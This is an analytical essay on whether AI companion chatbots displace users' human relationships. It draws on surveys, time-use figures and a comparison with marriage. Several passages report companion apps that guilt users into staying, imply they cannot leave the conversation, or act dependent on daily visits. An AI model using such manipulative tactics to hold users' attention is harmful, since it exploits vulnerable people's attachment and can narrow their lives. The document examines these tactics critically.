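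Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has made the same argument in terms of supply and demand. According to the Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy*, he said that the average American has fewer than three friends but needs around 15, and that AI would not replace human friends. Zuckerberg has a commercial interest in this view. Even if people want more friends, spending their evenings with a chatbot might make human friends harder to find.

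AI could also give people more time for each other by doing their work faster. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers both this possibility and its opposite, in which someone asks a chatbot a question instead of a colleague and misses a conversation that might have led to lunch together. Either effect could change human contact even among people who use AI only for work and have never wanted a companion.

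A more serious objection is that a companion can reduce contact with other people without taking time from it. Bloom draws on the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, who described loneliness as a biological signal like hunger or pain. Someone who feels lonely on Sunday night may ring a friend on Monday. If a chatbot removes the feeling on Sunday, they may never make that call, even though the friend was asleep during the chat. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Synthetic companions, real risks* similarly calls companions "digital painkillers" that relieve strain but can stop people from learning to cope with it. The argument parallels the need-based explanation of why married people see less of their friends.

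Bloom makes an exception for people who cannot act on the signal, such as some who are very old or cognitively impaired. For them loneliness is only suffering, and Bloom thinks relieving it is humane. The philosopher Robert Sparrow disagrees about older people, arguing in Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* that a digital companion may make someone feel less lonely for a moment but "doesn't change the fact that they're still alone". Both could be right about the facts, but they differ over whether relief is worth having if the isolation remains, and over whether families and care homes would use it as a reason to spend less time with the person.

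*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) raises the same worry about people who are lonely because of disability, stigma, remote homes or unpredictable shifts. They have the most to gain from company on demand. But relying on a service that always affirms them could make it harder to practise the patience and tolerate the disagreement that human relationships require, without fixing the work schedules or poor transport that isolate them. Someone who works nights and talks to a chatbot at 4 a.m. is probably not replacing human company, but it becomes a problem if they still prefer the chatbot to people after their shifts change.

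### A secure base, or only a refuge?

In a stronger form of the addition view, AI companions could encourage people to seek out other people. This idea comes from attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. A parent is a safe haven when a frightened child runs to them, and a secure base when the child explores more confidently because they trust that the parent will be there. Later researchers applied both ideas to adult relationships.

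De Freitas argues that companion users show the four usual signs of attachment. They seek closeness to the companion, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it. If they do draw confidence from it, some of that confidence should carry over into the rest of their lives. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented companion came to feel more connected to their university, but calls the evidence for this fourth sign, known as a secure base, the most tentative. The comparison group received no intervention, so the students might have gained as much from any other form of support.

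A haven and a base could have opposite effects on a person's social network. A woman nervous about a first date might talk it over with her companion and then go, or she might feel better and stay at home. She could truthfully say in both cases that the companion had supported her, so only a record of what she did next would distinguish them. Many users report comfort, which is good evidence that companions serve as havens but almost none that they serve as bases.

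A secure base also has to be dependable. De Freitas notes that sudden updates can change a companion's apparent personality and leave attached users anxious, while companions that try to guilt users into staying discourage exploration directly. Knox and colleagues want companions to respond warmly when a user goes out and to encourage time with friends and family. The secure-base argument is much more plausible for a companion like this, which companies could build, than for one that begs the user to stay.

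### Can a companion that always approves teach anyone to talk?

Companions might also help people practise for human interaction, which Axios gives as one reason people use them. Its best example is Noora, a specialised chatbot from a Stanford study. Autistic adults practised conversations with it and developed empathy skills that carried over to real life. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius accepts that chatbots help some people converse better with their human friends, although she thinks a world in which they replaced those friends would be a dystopia. Knox and colleagues also list rehearsal as a possible benefit. Someone who dreads telling a flatmate to move out can try several ways of saying it on a chatbot at no risk.

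AI companions may be poor social coaches because a coach has to point out mistakes. Bloom compares social learning to a comedian improving an act by bombing on stage, and imagines a teenager who never learns to recognise boredom because the companion is always captivated. A chatbot also follows every obscure reference and never has to leave. A user could have hundreds of pleasant conversations with it and become worse at judging when another person wants to stop talking.

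Some of this may be fixable. Users can ask for less flattery and more disagreement, as Bloom says, and Sara Megan Kay, who blogs about her AI husband, told Axios that he "isn't afraid to tell me no". But Alex Cardinell, chief executive of the companion company Nomi.AI, called sycophancy the hardest problem in companion AI. People also need to practise more than disagreement. Kay's companion can disagree with her, but it cannot be late for work because of an argument or decide to spend Christmas elsewhere. Text chat also gives no practice with tone of voice, eye contact or joining a conversation between three people who already know each other.

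Companies that sell AI companions have financial reasons both to discourage and to encourage their users' human relationships. A company that earns money from long conversations loses revenue if it sends users out to meet people. A company that charges a flat subscription profits more from customers who chat less but keep paying, because each conversation costs money to run. A parent might also pay extra for a companion with a record of helping shy teenagers make friends. It is uncertain whether such products would outsell companions that flatter their users.

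The user's intention also matters. In a US survey that De Freitas cites, 18% of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions, so most had other purposes. Someone who wants to complain about work or act out a romance may be strengthening existing habits. Noora is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can teach conversation, but weak evidence that ordinary companions do. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) notes from existing research that some users may rehearse ways to stay calm around people, while constant validation may gradually turn other users away from human contact.

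### Little change: lonely people download the app

The third prediction is that loneliness leads people to use AI companions. Isolated people have more reason than others to want a companion, so users would be lonelier than average even if the app had no effect on them. Higher loneliness among users therefore doesn't show that companions make people lonely, though people often explain it that way.

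Few researchers argue that selection, in which lonely people seek out chatbots, is the whole explanation, but several treat it as a serious possibility. In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, Fang, who worked on a study of heavy ChatGPT use, asked whether loneliness was increasing use or use was increasing loneliness. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* strongly criticizes companions, especially for children, but calls it unclear whether chatbots contribute to loneliness or attract people already looking for connection. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* cites a finding that people with smaller networks are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. This finding fits selection well, although the paper draws the opposite conclusion and calls reliance on chatbots dangerous.

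The Princeton researchers Guingrich and Graziano may come closest to defending the view. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), they found that three weeks with Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. They also stress the importance of users' prior needs. People who most wanted company attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, and people who did so reported a larger impact on their relationships. However, they do not conclude that using a companion is merely a sign of isolation. They consider the link a possible cause for concern because more people now want connection.

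Other research on networks makes small effects plausible. In convoy theory, ties change mostly when people's roles do, and a chatbot doesn't change anyone's job or address. Most people who have tried a companion feel no bond with it. Friendship was also declining before ChatGPT existed. Brookings reports that 33% of US adults had ten or more close friends in 1990 and 13% have now, while the share with none rose from 3% to 12% by 2021.

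Knox and colleagues report that video game companies have used similar reasoning successfully in court, arguing that plaintiffs' existing tendencies towards obsessive behaviour, rather than the games, were responsible for the harm. These victories do not settle whether the games contributed, because the burden of proof is on the plaintiff and a company can win by raising enough doubt. Companies that make AI companions have the same reason to favour this explanation, so independent evidence is important.

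The main weakness of the third prediction is that selection and displacement can both be true. A man with three friends might download a companion because he is lonely, then let one friendship lapse because he no longer feels the need to keep it up. Zhang and colleagues also argue that people who begin with other uses can drift into companionship through repeated conversation. If many users arrive that way, isolation at the start cannot explain everything that happens to them later.

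An average can also hide large changes. Suppose half of all users see people for two hours more each week because they have gained confidence, and the other half see people for two hours less. The average change is zero, even though every user's social life has changed. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes such a split in earlier research, with some users gaining social confidence and others at risk of further isolation. Researchers would have to look at different kinds of users separately to distinguish no effect from two opposite effects.

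### What each prediction means for a network

For time with people, a single equation covers all three predictions. Let *h* be the hours a week that someone spends with a companion, and *s* the share of those hours that would otherwise have gone to people. Let *g* be any further change in time with people that the companion brings about, for example through greater confidence. Then

change in weekly hours with people = *g* − *s* × *h*

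Someone who spends seven hours a week with a companion loses 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 hours of human company if 30% of that time would have gone to friends and nothing else changes. If all seven hours would have gone to television and the practice leads to one extra hour out, they gain an hour. If Bloom is right about the signal, *g* could be negative, and contact would fall even for someone who chats only at night. Little change means that both terms are close to zero, though the total could also be zero because they cancel out.

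The other outcomes need separate predictions, because someone can see less of their friends for years before losing any.

| Outcome | Replacement | Addition | Little change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with people | Fall as use grows | Stay the same, or rise if confidence improves | Stay the same, often at an already low level |
| New friendships | Fewer, as people go out less or expect more | As many, or more with practice | As few or as many as before |
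| Network size | Shrinks slowly, perhaps for users' friends too | Stable or larger | Changes with age and life events as usual |
| Loneliness | May ease at first, then rises | Falls | Higher than average before and after use begins |

Changes in loneliness over a few weeks are a poor way to choose between the predictions. Users could feel less lonely at first whether a companion replaced their relationships or added to them, and the difference would appear only when they needed practical help, such as someone to collect them from hospital. The number of new friendships is more informative but takes longer to measure. If a companion reduces that number only slightly, a user's network might look normal for years, as it can with a romantic partner.

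### Where the predictions divide

One point of disagreement is whether AI companions are comparable to spouses. Researchers have found that new couples withdraw from other people, which gives some reason to expect companions to replace human relationships if they take up time and meet emotional needs as a partner does. But a spouse also brings relatives and friends, and couples' contacts outside the family seem to recover after about two years. A companion brings no relatives or friends and makes no claim on the user's home, money or children, so it could add fewer relationships than a spouse does and also displace fewer. People who expect little change can reasonably doubt that companions belong in the same category as marriage, since most users feel no bond with them.

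Researchers also disagree about whether companion use causes loneliness. Surveys of current users alone cannot settle this, because observational studies cannot separate the effects of AI from differences that already existed, as Zhao and colleagues note. Knowing what happens when people stop using companions would help. If companions replace people, former users should gradually see more of their friends and feel less lonely. If companions provide additional company, stopping should make users lonelier, at least for a while. If use is only a sign of isolation, stopping should change little.

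A fall in human contact would be a separate and possibly more important finding, since it would be evidence that AI companions replace human relationships even if loneliness did not rise. De Freitas considers the studies suggesting substitution important but limited, partly because the main ones had no comparison group without AI. Better studies would need to question users' friends and relatives too, since Zhang and colleagues' argument about lost time concerns people who may never have used a companion app.

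The remaining disagreement is about how long any effects last and whether they depend on age. Three weeks may be long enough to detect relief but too short to detect a friendship that someone failed to make. A 19-year-old is still building the network that will supply many later friends, so practising conversation with a chatbot, or staying home to talk to one, could matter for decades. An 80-year-old has less time for such effects to accumulate and may have fewer people to withdraw from. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that companion use among older adults in Guangzhou was associated with lower loneliness, particularly for those with fewer human ties. The addition view would suggest this result for people with little company, but the finding comes from a single survey and doesn't show whether a 19-year-old would be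 better off without the app.

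## Whether an AI companion does what a spouse does to a network

Marriage affects a person's social network through several features at once, and an AI companion has only some of them. The table lists each feature and whether a companion has it.

| Feature | What it does to a married person's other ties | Whether a companion has it |
|---|---|---|
| Time together | Narrows them, mostly early on | Yes, up to hours a day for heavy users |
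| Emotional closeness | Narrows them, by reducing the need for other confidants | Often, though usually to a lesser degree |
| Relatives and friends brought in | Widens them | No |
| Shared home and children | Shifts contact from friends to neighbours | Only in role play |
| Mutual obligation | Takes time, but creates duties to in-laws too | One-sided, though some apps imitate need |
| Public recognition | Probably widens them, as people invite the couple | Seldom |
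| How the bond ends | Divorce removes in-laws, and friends matter more afterwards | Deletion, shutdown or a software change, with no in-laws to lose |

Marriage both narrows and widens a person's social network. A husband who takes up someone's evenings is also the reason they spend Sundays with his sister. An AI companion has most of the features that narrow a network, but it can take up someone's evenings without connecting them to a family.

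### Is it a close relationship at all?

Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, tested chatbots against definitions of a relationship that psychologists had developed for people. The least demanding requires only interdependence, meaning each party's actions affect the other. Chatbots meet this definition because a user's messages alter the replies, and the replies can alter the user's mood or habits. A close relationship also requires that the influence be strong, frequent and long-lasting, and that the two do many different things together.

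Chatbots do best on frequency. Conversations with XiaoIce, a Microsoft companion, grew from an average of five turns to 23 over six generations of the software, and 19 Replika users in one survey averaged two to three hours a day. Chatbots do less well on duration. In a survey of 92 companion users, the average relationship had lasted about six months, and Smith and colleagues argued that even long relationships lacked continuity because the software retained so little. They expected memory to improve soon, and companion apps now sell long-term memory as a feature, so this objection has probably weakened.

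The other two criteria are harder to meet. Users discuss topics from sex to current affairs with their companions, but they can only talk, and a chatbot cannot cook a meal or raise a child with them. Influence also runs mostly from the chatbot to the user. Some Replika users changed their habits on the chatbot's advice, but they could change only what it wrote.

Smith and colleagues also compared the support that chatbots and people provide. Chatbots can offer sympathy and advice, sometimes in words that readers rate as more compassionate than those of trained crisis workers, but they cannot collect anyone from the airport or take food to a sick friend. A companion should therefore threaten ties with friends who mainly listen more than ties with neighbours who give practical help, such as keeping a spare key.

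### How close users feel

In a survey of 101 Replika users that Smith and colleagues describe, participants felt closer to the chatbot than to a close friend, a colleague or an acquaintance. Only a close family member ranked higher. How close users feel depends heavily on the product, though. Users of a general-purpose assistant placed it below their human relationships, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. ChatGPT has far more users than Replika, so the second result probably describes more people.

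*The Imitation of Intimacy* (Masterson, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan study, directly compared AI companions with human partners. The researchers surveyed 150 US adults, of whom 50 had a partner they saw in person, 50 had a long-distance partner, and 50 had a relationship with a chatbot that met the study's definition of intimacy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they and their partner or chatbot confided in each other and how well it or the partner responded.

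Average intimacy was 5.70 with chatbots, 6.16 with long-distance partners and 6.18 with partners seen in person. Judging by the standard errors, the gap between chatbots and people is about half a standard deviation, a medium effect. Long-distance couples also depend on screens, yet they felt as close as couples who met in person, so the lack of a body does not seem to explain why chatbots scored lower. Still, 27 of the 50 people in the chatbot group hoped for a physical version of their companion.

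Masterson and colleagues also concluded that companions can be about as satisfying as human partners, because the type of relationship did not significantly predict satisfaction. Their analysis, however, compared people with equal levels of intimacy, and the chatbot users had less of it. In their data, one standard deviation more intimacy went with 0.56 standard deviations more satisfaction. The intimacy gap alone would therefore predict satisfaction about 0.3 standard deviations lower among chatbot users:

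0.5 × 0.56 ≈ 0.3

Fifty people per group is too few to detect a difference of that size reliably. The chatbot users had also all chosen to be in these relationships, so their ratings reflect attached users rather than everyone who has tried a companion.

Feeling close is also weaker than attachment in the psychological sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that bonds with chatbots and robots can be personally meaningful but that the evidence does not show true attachment. De Freitas, as described earlier, thinks users do show the signs of it. The dispute may matter less than it seems for a person's network, because someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day may then feel no need to ring a friend, whether or not the bond counts as attachment.

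AI companions may be unable to offer one part of closeness, the feeling of being chosen. Smith and colleagues point out that people enjoy being chosen by someone who could have chosen otherwise, and a chatbot has to accept whoever downloads it. In an experiment they describe, participants spent 20 minutes with a person face to face, a person online or a Replika chatbot. The chatbot conversations were the most positive in tone, but participants liked the human partners more. That gives users a reason to keep looking for people even when they enjoy talking to a companion.

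### No in-laws and no school gate

Married people meet their spouse's relatives without having to seek them out. Someone who marries into a family of ten will meet most of them within a year or so, whether or not they get on. Even a solitary spouse usually has a mother and a colleague or two. An AI companion has no family to introduce, and Smith and colleagues note that nobody meets new friends through a chatbot's social network.

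PsyPost reported on a study by Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick in which Replika users described marrying their chatbots and having virtual children with them. Acting out these events may deepen the bond, but it does not have the social effects of real marriage and parenthood. For example, users do not meet other parents by taking a virtual child to birthday parties.

A wedding also makes a couple's relationship public. Friends then invite both partners, and relatives start to treat the newcomer as family. Users of AI companions often avoid such publicity. Participants in a study of 29 Replika users, cited by Smith and colleagues, said they hesitated to tell friends and family about their chatbot partner. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which draws on a survey of 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviews with 30, likewise describes people struggling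 to reconcile these relationships with social norms.

Keeping an AI companion secret could by itself narrow a person's network. A woman who spends her evenings with a companion but tells her sister she was watching television has less to talk about with her sister, and perhaps a reason to keep visits short. This effect should fade if companions become respectable. But public acceptance would not supply the relatives a spouse brings, and friends who knew about the companion still could not usefully invite it to dinner.

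### Can user communities take the place of in-laws?

Companion users meet each other online, and these communities are the most likely source of new human ties from having a companion. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit groups. The groups had a combined membership of about three million, nearly all of it in two large groups about Character.AI and chatbots in general. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the group for people with AI boyfriends and other AI partners, had 27,000 members. MIT Media Lab reports that it has more than 85,000 weekly visitors.

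For someone who has told nobody at home, a place to talk openly about a companion could be a real relief. Membership is still a poor measure of friendship. The AI-partner group had produced 4,160 posts between its start in August 2024 and October 2025, or

4,160 / 27,000 ≈ 0.15 posts per member

At least five in six members had therefore never started a discussion there, and the true share is probably higher because keen members post repeatedly. Some of these members will have commented on other people's posts, which the count leaves out. But most visitors seem only to read, and reading about a stranger's chatbot does not add anyone to their personal network.

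The few users who post often in forums about AI companions may well make friends there, as people do in forums about knitting or chronic illness. Those friendships would come from the forum, with the companion only as the shared interest. The friends are also likely to live far apart and to know none of each other's relatives, whereas in-laws already know one another. Researchers could test how much these forums add to members' networks by asking members whether they have met anyone from the group in person or would turn to one of them for help.

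The posts also contain some evidence about harm to existing relationships. Agarwal and colleagues sorted companions by the role users gave them, such as soulmate, coach or philosopher, and inferred signs of behavioural addiction from the text. One sign was life disruption, which covers damage to offline relationships and personal goals. It was more common with companions acting as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%) than with romantic companions, whose users more often described mood changes and strong attachment.

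This result fits poorly with the comparison to marriage, because if companions harmed other relationships by acting like a spouse, romantic companions should do the most damage. But the result may arise because people who use an AI coach are often already trying to repair some part of their lives and so have disruption to write about. Reddit posts also over-represent dramatic experiences, and the large Character.AI sample included only posts that had attracted many votes.

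### Companions that seem to need something

Marriage absorbs people's time partly because it creates obligations. A wife may cancel dinner with friends to look after a husband with flu. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, are concerned that chatbots could reduce time spent with people for the opposite reason, by offering the benefits of a relationship without the reciprocal effort it normally requires.

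Some companion apps do require effort from users, or appear to. Besides the guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes described earlier, De Freitas found replies implying that the user was not free to leave the conversation. Smith and colleagues describe other apps that unlock new abilities with frequent use, or that present the character as dependent on a daily visit. In a survey of 123 Replika users, those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

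Such tactics can narrow a user's social network as obligations to a spouse can, but marital duties also bring people into contact with relatives. Helping a husband's father move house or going to his niece's graduation keeps the wider family together. A companion's apparent needs concern only itself, so meeting them doesn't bring the user into contact with anyone else.

A spouse also frees up time, which a chatbot can hardly do. One parent can stay with the children while the other goes out, and two people who share the housework each have more free evenings than they would alone. Designing a chatbot to seem needy does not make up for this lack of practical help. Smith and colleagues write that users also miss out on the benefits of supporting or sacrificing for a partner, because a chatbot has no tangible needs.

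### When a companion disappears

Users can lose a companion overnight if the company goes bankrupt or changes its policy. In 2023 Replika's maker temporarily removed erotic role play, and some users felt their partner had become someone else. Smith and colleagues describe a study of Reddit posts from before and after the change, in which the daily share of negative posts rose and stayed higher for close to a month. In a survey of users, those who saw a greater change in their companion's identity also reported more mourning and worse mental health.

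A complete shutdown is closer to a death. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some former users told the communication researcher Jaime Banks that it was like losing a person. A company can also end access for one age group. According to Sacra, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s from 25 November, and would first limit them to two hours of conversation a day.

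Losing an AI companion may cause grief similar to losing a spouse, but it may not affect a person's network in the same way. Friends rally round a widow, but they won't know to support a man who never told anyone about his companion. If his contact with friends rises anyway, as it does after widowhood, the likely reason is that he needs them more. Studying shutdowns could therefore separate the effect of a person's need from that of friends' sympathy better than studying deaths can. The studies of companion loss that Smith and colleagues describe measured users' feelings rather than how often they saw other people.

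An AI companion is also much easier to replace than a spouse. A widow may take years to want another partner, and many never do, but a former Soulmate user could download Replika the same evening and describe the old character to it. Some users would find no comfort in this, but others might skip the period of loneliness in which people get back in touch with old friends.

### Users who already have a partner

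*Love Artificially* (Atwood, 2026) reports a 2026 survey in which 15% of the people aged 20 to 30 who described romantic encounters with AI were already in a committed human relationship. Brian Willoughby and Jason Carroll of Brigham Young University, who directed the survey, use the figure to argue against the assumption that only single people have AI partners. Still, most romantic users in that age group have no committed partner for a companion to compete with.

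When someone with a partner uses an AI companion, the partner is probably the person most at risk of being displaced. People use companions largely at home and in spare moments, when the other person there is often a spouse. Many married people also confide mainly in their spouse, so that is the relationship a companion that listens well would most easily duplicate. A standard network questionnaire would miss the change, because someone who now tells a chatbot about their worries will still list their husband or wife.

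Willoughby told Atwood that companions can destabilise real relationships, especially once a spouse begins to prefer the AI. More than 20% of survey participants who had chatted with a simulated romantic partner preferred it to a real person, and 42% agreed that AI programs were easier to talk to than people. These answers don't show whether the preference came before or after trouble in the relationship. MIT Media Lab describes some users who turned to an AI lover during hard times in their marriage, so in some couples the trouble comes first.

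If companions do break up some couples, they could affect a person's network more than the hours of use suggest. Divorce usually ends ties with in-laws too, so a person could lose a dozen relatives, not only a spouse. AI could also help preserve these ties. David Wingate, a computer scientist at the same university, told Atwood that AI can be valuable for rehearsing difficult conversations with a loved one. If rehearsing helps a couple argue less and stay together, they keep both sets of relatives.

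Willoughby expects that some single young adults will treat AI as "good enough for now" and put off dating. They would then also go longer without a partner's family and friends, though they may have more time for their own. Willoughby's prediction is still a forecast, and young people were already marrying later before AI companions existed.

### A time budget

Estimates of how long people spend with a companion vary widely. According to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, Character.AI's chief executive gave an average of 80 minutes a day, close to YouTube's 84. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated almost two and a half hours. New Replika users in a two-week study cited by Smith and colleagues spent about 20 minutes on the first day and about 10 minutes a day from the third.

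The table shows how many minutes of human company each kind of user would lose per day if 10%, 30% or 50% of their time with an AI companion would otherwise have gone to people.

| Share taken from people | New Replika user (10 minutes a day) | Average Character.AI user (80 minutes) | Apptopia's estimate (150 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 8 | 15 |
| 30% | 3 | 24 | 45 |
| 50% | 5 | 40 | 75 |

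A loss of 24 minutes would be about two thirds of the time Americans now spend socialising on an average day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 35 minutes a day socialising and communicating in 2025, down from 41 minutes in 2015. For those aged 15 to 24, the average has fallen from an hour to 35 minutes in 20 years, according to Pandey's *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (2026).

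Most people do not socialise for 35 minutes every day. Only 30% did any on an average day in 2025, so on the days when they did, it lasted

35 / 0.30 ≈ 117 minutes

On average, people socialise on about two days a week, for nearly two hours at a time. Losing 24 minutes a day means losing 168 minutes a week, or about one and a half outings. Someone who used to go out twice a week would go out only twice every three weeks. At 10%, they would miss about one outing every two weeks, which is easy to overlook.

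The 50% row is impossible for an average person if the time comes only from socialising, because it requires 40 minutes and only 35 are available. The survey undercounts time with others because it records only the main activity, so dinner with friends counts as eating and watching a film with a flatmate counts as television. Even so, the small total suggests that most of a heavy user's time with an AI companion comes from other activities.

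Other screen time is the obvious source of time for an AI companion. Americans watch television for 2.6 hours a day, and 15- to 19-year-olds spend another 1.5 hours on games and leisure computing. Apptopia tracked people who used Netflix before and after downloading Character.AI and found that their viewing fell from about 50 minutes a day to about 30. That 20-minute drop equals 13% of the firm's estimate for daily use of the app, and it covers only one streaming service. The comparison had no control group, so some of these people might have watched less anyway.

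Averages also obscure the heaviest users, who matter most. A few people who chat for six hours a day raise the mean well above typical use, and they may have had little company to lose. The arithmetic also leaves out indirect effects, but experiments that capture both direct and indirect effects suggest that contact can fall. Fortune (2026) reports that people assigned to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days saw less of friends and family, and Zhao and colleagues found that people socialised more after giving up AI assistants, which they had used mostly for work.

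### What the comparison with marriage predicts

If AI companions affected networks as partners do, users would see less of their friends at first and more of them again after a couple of years. For most users the initial drop should be small and short, because interest in chatbots fades quickly, and someone who loses interest within a month has had little time to neglect anyone. In interviews over 12 weeks, some new Replika users described a honeymoon period of intense use followed by a decline.

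The prediction is less favourable for the minority who stay with a companion. Couples probably return to their friends partly because they can go together and each partner has friends who want to see them both. A companion provides neither reason. Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, point out that chatbots exist only on a screen and always reply, whereas a person may leave a message unanswered. A partner who is sometimes busy or bad-tempered gives the other a reason to go out. The recovery seen in couples after two years should therefore be among the findings that apply least well to companions.

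The analogy also fails because marriage, unlike an AI companion, can replace the ties that people lose. A newly married man may see two old friends less often but gain a brother-in-law he likes and, later, the parents of his children's friends, so the people in his network change more than its size does. A companion user has no equivalent source of new people, so his network could end up smaller than the married man's even if he loses fewer friends.

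A closer human parallel would be a long-distance partner whom nobody else has met. Such a partner can take up every evening and hear every secret without introducing the person to any friends or relatives. But long-distance couples usually hope to live in the same place one day, when they would meet each other's friends and relatives. A user could live with an AI companion in this way only if companies put these systems into robots, and a robot would still have no family to introduce.

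## Why companion users are lonelier, and how far surveys can explain it

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that lonely people are over-represented among those who turn to AI for emotional support. AI companions could make people lonelier by taking up their evenings without introducing them to anyone, but the gap could also arise solely because lonely people are more likely to seek out AI companions. Whether a survey can distinguish these explanations depends on whom the researchers asked, what they measured and when.

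### What Character.AI users reported

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported one of the most detailed surveys in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in final form in 2026. They surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, recruited through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. Participants had to have used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Half had used it for over a year, and about 60% had a romantic partner. Of these participants, 237 also shared chat logs for an extra $20, providing 4,664 conversations and 464,687 messages.

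The share of companionship users depends heavily on the measure. When participants had to pick one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose the social or relational option. When they described their relationship with the chatbot in a few words of their own, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "companion". Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of the donated conversations, though this figure probably includes some fiction. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* includes an example of emotional support in which a user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds more like a fantasy game than a real problem in the user's life.

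The researchers measured well-being as the average of six answers on a scale from 1 to 7, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support from other people and a sense of belonging. They measured network size by asking how many relatives and how many friends participants could talk to about private matters, which is close to a count of the personal network. They also scored how intensely participants used chatbots and how comfortable they felt telling chatbots personal things.

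Users whose main reason for use was companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than other users of the same age, gender, relationship status, length of use and intensity of use. The paper calls this a standardised β, but the model's baseline of 4.57 shows that well-being kept its seven-point scale. The spread of the six answers implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the gap is a little over a third of a standard deviation, which is between a small and a medium effect. It is almost the same as the gap between single people and people with a partner in the same model (0.47 points), with single people scoring lower. Companionship was also associated with lower well-being when the researchers measured companionship from relationship descriptions (−0.32) or chat logs (−0.27).

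People with smaller networks were slightly more likely to seek companionship. Those with one standard deviation fewer confidants were about three percentage points more likely to name companionship as their main reason. Relationship descriptions showed a similar link that was not quite statistically significant, and the chat logs showed no link. People with smaller networks also felt more willing to confide in chatbots (β = −0.10). However, single users were slightly less likely than users with a partner to say they came for companionship, which does not fit well with the idea that companions mainly stand in for a spouse.

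### Heavy use and confiding

More intense use went with higher well-being overall, by 0.27 points per standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues also found that the well-being gap between companionship users and others was wider among intense users. It would be easy to conclude that the more people use a companion, the worse they feel, but the coefficients do not support this. For each standard deviation of extra intensity, well-being differed by

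other users: +0.30

companionship users: 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Among people who came for companionship, heavy users were therefore no worse off than light users. The gap between this group and people with other motives widened because heavy users in the second group reported higher well-being than light users in that group.

Disclosure followed a different pattern. Feeling comfortable confiding in chatbots went with slightly higher well-being among users with other motives (+0.08), but clearly lower well-being among companionship users (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). In the chat logs, 60.8% of highly disclosing conversations involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Someone in a crisis has more to confide, so the low well-being could easily have come first. Both patterns also rest on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason, and neither was statistically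 significant when the researchers identified companionship users by relationship descriptions instead.

The results for people with few friends are also easy to misread. In Zhang and colleagues' model, more intense chatbot use went with higher well-being, especially for people with small social networks. Each standard deviation of intensity went with well-being 0.36 points higher for someone whose network was one standard deviation below average, and 0.14 points higher for someone whose network was one standard deviation above. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) instead reports that intense use among people with small networks went with poor well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefits of having friends, but it fits equally well with chatbots being most useful to people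 who have few.

For companionship use in particular, the link with well-being did not vary meaningfully with network size. Companions did not seem to make up for a lack of friends or to be especially bad for people without friends.

### Which came first?

Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran the study, told Stanford HAI that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey could not show this, because each person answered it only once. The paper itself states that its findings cannot establish cause and effect.

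One alternative is reverse causation, in which low well-being leads people to use companions. Suppose a man's closest friends move away in spring, and in summer he starts talking to a Character.AI character for company. A survey in autumn would find companionship use and low well-being together, although the low well-being came first. Reverse causation can also occur long after someone downloads the app, if they chat more in bad months.

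Confounding could link chatbot use to loneliness even if neither affected the other. Social anxiety, for example, can stop someone from making friends and also make them like a chatbot that never judges them. Anxious people would then be both lonelier and more likely to seek companionship from AI. The Character.AI survey did not measure social anxiety, so the researchers could not adjust for it.

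Both examples involve selection, and many users describe something like it. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions in which people often said they had turned to AI because they lacked social connections in their daily lives. Others describe displacement. One Character.AI user wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore." These accounts are good evidence that both happen to some people, but not of how common either is.

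### How a harmless app can look harmful

A formula shows how much of a gap selection can create:

observed slope = true effect + (effect of prior isolation on loneliness × slope of prior isolation on use)

Surveys find a difference in loneliness between companion users and non-users, but some of it may exist because the users were more isolated to begin with. If isolation makes people lonely and isolated people are more likely to become users, a survey will overstate any harm from companions.

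In an invented population of 1,000 adults, 240 are isolated. On a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, isolated people average 50 and everyone else averages 40. Then 100 people start using a companion app that has no effect on loneliness.

| Invented example | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated beforehand (average loneliness 50) | 60 | 180 |
| Not isolated beforehand (average loneliness 40) | 40 | 720 |
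| Average loneliness of the whole group | 46 | 42 |

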